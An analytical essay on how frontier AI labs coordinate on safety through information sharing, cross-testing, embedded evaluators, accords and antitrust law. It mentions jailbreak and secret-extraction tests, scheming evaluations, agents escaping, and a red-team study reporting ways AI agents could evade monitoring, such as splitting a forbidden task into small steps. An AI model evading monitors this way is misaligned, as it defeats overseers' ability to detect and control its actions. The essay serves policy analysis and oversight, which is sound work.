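The AI industry launched the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in July 2023. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all its members signed an agreement to share safety information. The companies' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out what the agreement should cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

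The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak that gets past a model's safeguards; threats, such as a group trying to steal a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help make biological weapons. If Google found a prompt that made its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the same prompt might work on Claude. Google could warn Anthropic, and both companies could fix their models before an attacker found the prompt.

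The agreement doesn't cover ordinary research results, such as a training method that failed to make a model more honest. It therefore does little to reduce the duplication that outsiders complained about in 2023.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared the information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them make their models safer. It gives neither the number of warnings nor an example of a fix. Some secrecy is sensible, because a list of working jailbreaks would be useful to attackers. But the Forum could publish how many warnings its members sent in a year, and how quickly the recipients acted on them, without helping attackers.

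The best public example of the labs using the Forum is from April 2026. A blog post called *Frontier Model Forum*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sharing ways to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese rivals. In distillation, a company trains a model on another model's answers. Stopping this protects the revenue of all three labs. This suggests that they will use the Forum when their interests coincide, but it isn't much evidence that a lab would send a warning that embarrassed it.

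Outsiders can't check what members share. Because sharing is voluntary, a company that keeps a warning to itself hasn't broken the agreement.

The Frontier Model Forum has also produced some common guidance. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: those to publish, those to show only to trusted experts and those to keep private. The Forum called these tiers preliminary. The report also describes an emerging consensus on how much biological ability should trigger further tests or stronger safeguards. A common minimum would help, since labs define their thresholds differently.

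It also planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing information, and recommended learning from cybersecurity, where companies have exchanged warnings about attackers for much longer.

### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results together in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company switched off some safeguards around its own models that would have interfered with the tests.

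Some of OpenAI's tests checked whether a model obeys its developer when a user tells it to do something else. In one, the developer's instructions contained a secret password and users tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and o3 never revealed it. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, although in one scenario the gap with o3 disappeared after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automated grader. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of factual questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and made more things up. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off.

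Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned.

These results don't reliably show which company's models were safer. OpenAI's staff had found many of the attacks by working with particular models, then replayed the same prompts on the others, so a model could do well because the attacks suited a different model's weaknesses. OpenAI also knew its own models much better than Anthropic's, and warned against drawing sweeping conclusions. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and was already replacing the OpenAI models tested.

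The exercise was more useful as a check on each company's testing. Anthropic's tests included situations, such as whistleblowing, that OpenAI's research did not emphasise, and in this way a rival's tests work like an independent replication. Still, OpenAI wrote that it was already working on problems that generally matched the weaknesses Anthropic found, so the tests seem to have confirmed known problems more than they revealed new ones.

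Either company could have withdrawn at any time. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests, in a dispute over terms of use. A safety check that depends on a competitor's goodwill can end because of a commercial quarrel. OpenAI wrote in its report that it looked forward to "future iterations", but if the two companies have repeated the tests, they have done so with much less publicity.

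### Evaluators with a desk at the lab

A permanent outside evaluator is less likely to be drawn into such quarrels because it doesn't sell a competing model. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a great idea and promised to do the same.

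In October, Anthropic announced an arrangement that gives six METR staff more access than its other evaluators have. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

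METR now has people inside both companies, so it could in principle carry lessons between them. If its staff discover that one lab's monitoring software misses agents that split a forbidden task into small steps, they probably can't describe that software to the other lab. But they can ask the other lab whether it has tested for split tasks, because that question needn't reveal any secrets. An evaluator who has seen two labs will also know better which questions to ask at a third.

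Published findings can also help labs other than the one tested. Before OpenAI announced its November agreements, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system it uses to monitor its AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. It also reports that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all of these runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It may have already planned this change, but this is the clearest case in which outside scrutiny preceded a specific improvement at a lab. Other labs that read the report can check whether they have the same gap.

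The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, because examiners work for a government that can fine a bank or restrict its business. If a lab ignores METR's advice, METR can only publish its concerns or leave, and an evaluator that wants to stay has a reason to be tactful. Publication is therefore the main penalty in these agreements, and every redaction weakens it, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment did.

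### From a call to slow down to a standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, but it can fine them or expel them from the industry. Its power comes from the law, which requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join. A government agency supervises FINRA.

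Amodei went further in an essay of 12 September, calling for common safety standards and for limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from the American and other democratic governments. Amodei also ranked possible agreements with rival states by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be hardest. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, publicly agreed the same day, but they set no date, no measure of speed and no way to tell whether anyone had slowed down.

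Talks about a standards body made more progress. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch one by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The labs had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

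The authority was still a plan in early December. It would copy FINRA's tasks but have no equivalent of the law that makes brokers join or the agency that supervises FINRA. The reports do not explain how it would punish a company that ignored its standards. Its reach is also uncertain, because the three companies can set rules for themselves but cannot impose them on SpaceX, Meta or a Chinese developer.

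If it does open, its most useful task may be certifying auditors. It would also have to set out what they must check, because AI still has no equivalent of accounting standards.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force but leaves room for later laws or regulations.

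The accord originally had no deadlines. A White House task force, led by the director of national intelligence, met the six companies on 3 December and agreed some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
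| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The controls are partly a response to incidents like the July breach of Hugging Face. The White House wants the controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

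The accord includes dates, which make it easier to check than most of the declarations of 2026. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge. The companies set their own minimum standards, so one could adopt strict controls and another weak ones without either breaking the accord. The accord also sets no deadline for finishing the audits.

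When the task force began work in October, it told labs to report rogue behaviour by their models. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the companies' pledges remain voluntary, so the threat of a future law is the nearest thing to a penalty.

### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". A company that decided testing wasn't appropriate could refuse it without clearly breaking its promise. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) notes that the Paris Call has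 no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

The Paris Call's promise to share alerts is more useful, because it includes governments, unlike the Forum's agreement between companies. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call, so it would not oblige Google to tell anyone if one of its agents escaped. Google belongs to the Forum, where warnings are voluntary, and has signed the White House Accord.

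The Forum and the accord each have six companies, but only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to both. Amazon and Microsoft are only in the Forum, while Nvidia and SpaceX signed only the accord. In an emergency, staff might have to work out which companies they could warn, and under which agreement.

### What competitors may agree

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts treat some, such as price-fixing agreements, as illegal without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Most exchanges about safety carry less legal risk than companies sometimes fear, but some come close to the conduct the law is meant to prevent.

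| What competitors share or agree | Usual legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on several models | Low | It helps fix a flaw and reveals little about business plans |
| Published safety tests of released models | Low | Customers and other developers learn the results too |
| A voluntary testing standard | Low to moderate | The risk rises if the standard shuts out other companies |
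| Private release dates or training plans | High | A company that knows its rivals' plans can compete less hard |
| A joint limit on training or a joint delay | Very high | Customers get less than competition would have given them |

The last row describes part of what Amodei proposed. On 18 September, six days after his essay, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs, who want to represent all paying subscribers, argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable. As evidence they cite the executives' replies to Amodei on 12 September and a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on governments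 to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking for regulation. The plaintiffs will have to show that the defendants made an agreement, not just that they held the same opinion. Approving replies on social media seem like weak evidence of an agreement, unless private talks went further. But even a weak case can make company lawyers nervous about letting safety staff talk to competitors.

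A safety motive may not protect an agreement between labs from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society had argued that competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The court rejected this because antitrust law assumes that competition is beneficial and leaves exceptions to Congress. Labs would be making a similar argument if they defended a joint slowdown on the grounds that racing makes AI dangerous.

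### Do the labs need a waiver?

Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said that OpenAI could start addressing safety without waiting for one. Both may be right, because they were talking about different steps. A lab can let METR into its offices or publish a test without a waiver, but it might well need one to agree with its rivals on how fast to train models.

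Federal officials have been cool towards an antitrust exemption for AI companies. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an attempt to pass one as part of a larger law. AI companies also approached regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests are compatible, though, because a company that thinks racing is dangerous would want a law, and would also want permission to make a private agreement in case no law passed.

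Some lawyers prefer a smaller change. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most experts on a panel opposed a formal exemption for rivals who agree to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities, but welcomed guidance from regulators.

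Guidance would be timely because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A few worked examples about AI, such as whether two labs may compare test results for unreleased models, would settle many of the questions that now go to company lawyers.

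Labs already have some protection under antitrust law. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Companies that register a joint research project with the government face smaller damages if they lose an antitrust lawsuit over it, and Congress has extended this protection to organisations that write standards. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, concludes that labs have more room for joint safety work than the argument about an antitrust waiver suggests.

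The experts seem right to prefer guidance for everything the labs have done together so far. Guidance wouldn't be enough for a private agreement to slow down, because it can explain the law but can't permit what the law forbids. A government could avoid the problem by ordering the slowdown itself, since companies that obey the same rule are not conspiring. Ferguson, one of the country's main antitrust enforcers, is also a vice-chair of the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines. His involvement makes a government challenge to those commitments unlikely, although customers could still sue.

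### A club for the biggest companies?

"Moat-digging" is the charge that large labs want safety rules because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. If a standard required $5 million of testing before each release, a company with billions in revenue could easily pay for it, but a university group or a small start-up might have to give up.

Developers who release their models' weights for anyone to download can't monitor how people use those models or withdraw them if something goes wrong. A standard that required every developer to do both would in effect ban open release, even of a harmless model.

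Standards bodies have served established companies before. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of an American fire safety association with people who would vote against approving plastic pipe. The association kept plastic pipe out of its code, and the Supreme Court later held that antitrust law could apply to the steel companies' actions. Labs could write standards against open models in a similar way, while believing they were protecting the public.

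The labs' defenders can reply that a dangerous model is just as dangerous if a small company makes it. Rules that apply only to models above a certain level of ability would exempt most small developers, and a public fund could pay for tests of open models. These are good answers, but they depend on who writes the rules. A standards authority planned by three of the largest developers should give votes to smaller companies, outside researchers and people who use open models. The objection is much weaker against the Forum's warnings or the embedded evaluators, which place no burden on anyone else.

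### Can the labs police themselves?

Trump praised the accord as "tremendous self-policing", and David Sacks, who advises him on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Critics dislike the accord because it relies on self-policing. Bill Gates said that month that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and the lawyer leading the subscribers' case argued that leaving safety to private agreements between profit-seeking companies could be catastrophic. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

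A strong argument for voluntary rules is that they are already in place. The labs asked for federal oversight of their standards body, but the White House could not agree to provide it. Waiting for a law would have kept auditors out of some companies for longer. A legislature can also turn a working voluntary standard into law fairly quickly.

A company that has signed an accord can more easily tell legislators that they needn't act, so the accord could delay the law that would make it enforceable. Whether it does will depend partly on what the auditors are allowed to publish. If they can report that a company failed, legislators will have better evidence than before. If only the company's board sees the results, the public will know little more than that an audit took place.

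The labs also choose most of their own overseers. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) notes that the two companies called for external checks while developing private ones, which left open who would regulate dangerous models. OpenAI's use of four groups, including METR and Apollo, offers some protection, because four are less likely than one to miss a problem or keep quiet about it. It would be better if an independent body assigned evaluators to labs.

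Another complaint is that the industry keeps creating bodies and declarations instead of acting. In the second half of 2026 it gained a planned standards authority, a White House accord, the Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles, and it already had the Forum. Some of this division of labour is sensible, since a group that passes on secret jailbreaks can't easily also write public standards. But safety staff have to attend all the meetings. The most specific improvements came from narrow tasks with a named owner. METR and Redwood examined one monitoring system, and two labs agreed on how to handle one set of cryptographic weaknesses. A new body should be able to name such a task before it hires a chief executive.

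### Do small successes lead to larger ones?

In a 2022 forum post, *AI coordination needs clear wins*, Evan Hubinger argued that the ability to get labs to cooperate grows through successful use. He therefore opposed saving influence for a major agreement, as people who hope for one sometimes want to do. On his view, once two labs have kept a small agreement, each knows that it can trust the other with a slightly larger one, and their lawyers and managers know how to arrange it. A field that waits for a crisis before asking for anything would have little influence when the crisis came.

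The history of Anthropic and OpenAI fits this account. They signed the Forum's agreement in March 2025, tested each other's models that summer, reportedly worked together against distillation in April 2026 and issued their joint statement on cryptography in December. Their dispute over access in 2025 did not end their cooperation. Trust also matters in an assurance game, where each side will act only if it is confident that the other will too.

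However, the same history has a simpler explanation. Both companies have large safety teams and face the same attackers, customers and regulators, so they might have cooperated in 2026 even if they had never cooperated before. Most of their joint work has been on problems where they gave up little by cooperating. Hubinger's argument would have stronger support if small agreements led them to share something commercially valuable, such as an unpublished safety method that also made models more useful.

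If Hubinger is right, the successes have to be visible. Warnings shared secretly through the Forum may build trust among its members, but they can't persuade anyone else that agreements work. Hiring the auditors due by 31 December could persuade outsiders, because six competing companies would have done something specific on time, and the auditors' published findings would show whether it had made a difference. But if the companies hire auditors and then give them little to examine, they will have learned that signing an agreement is enough.
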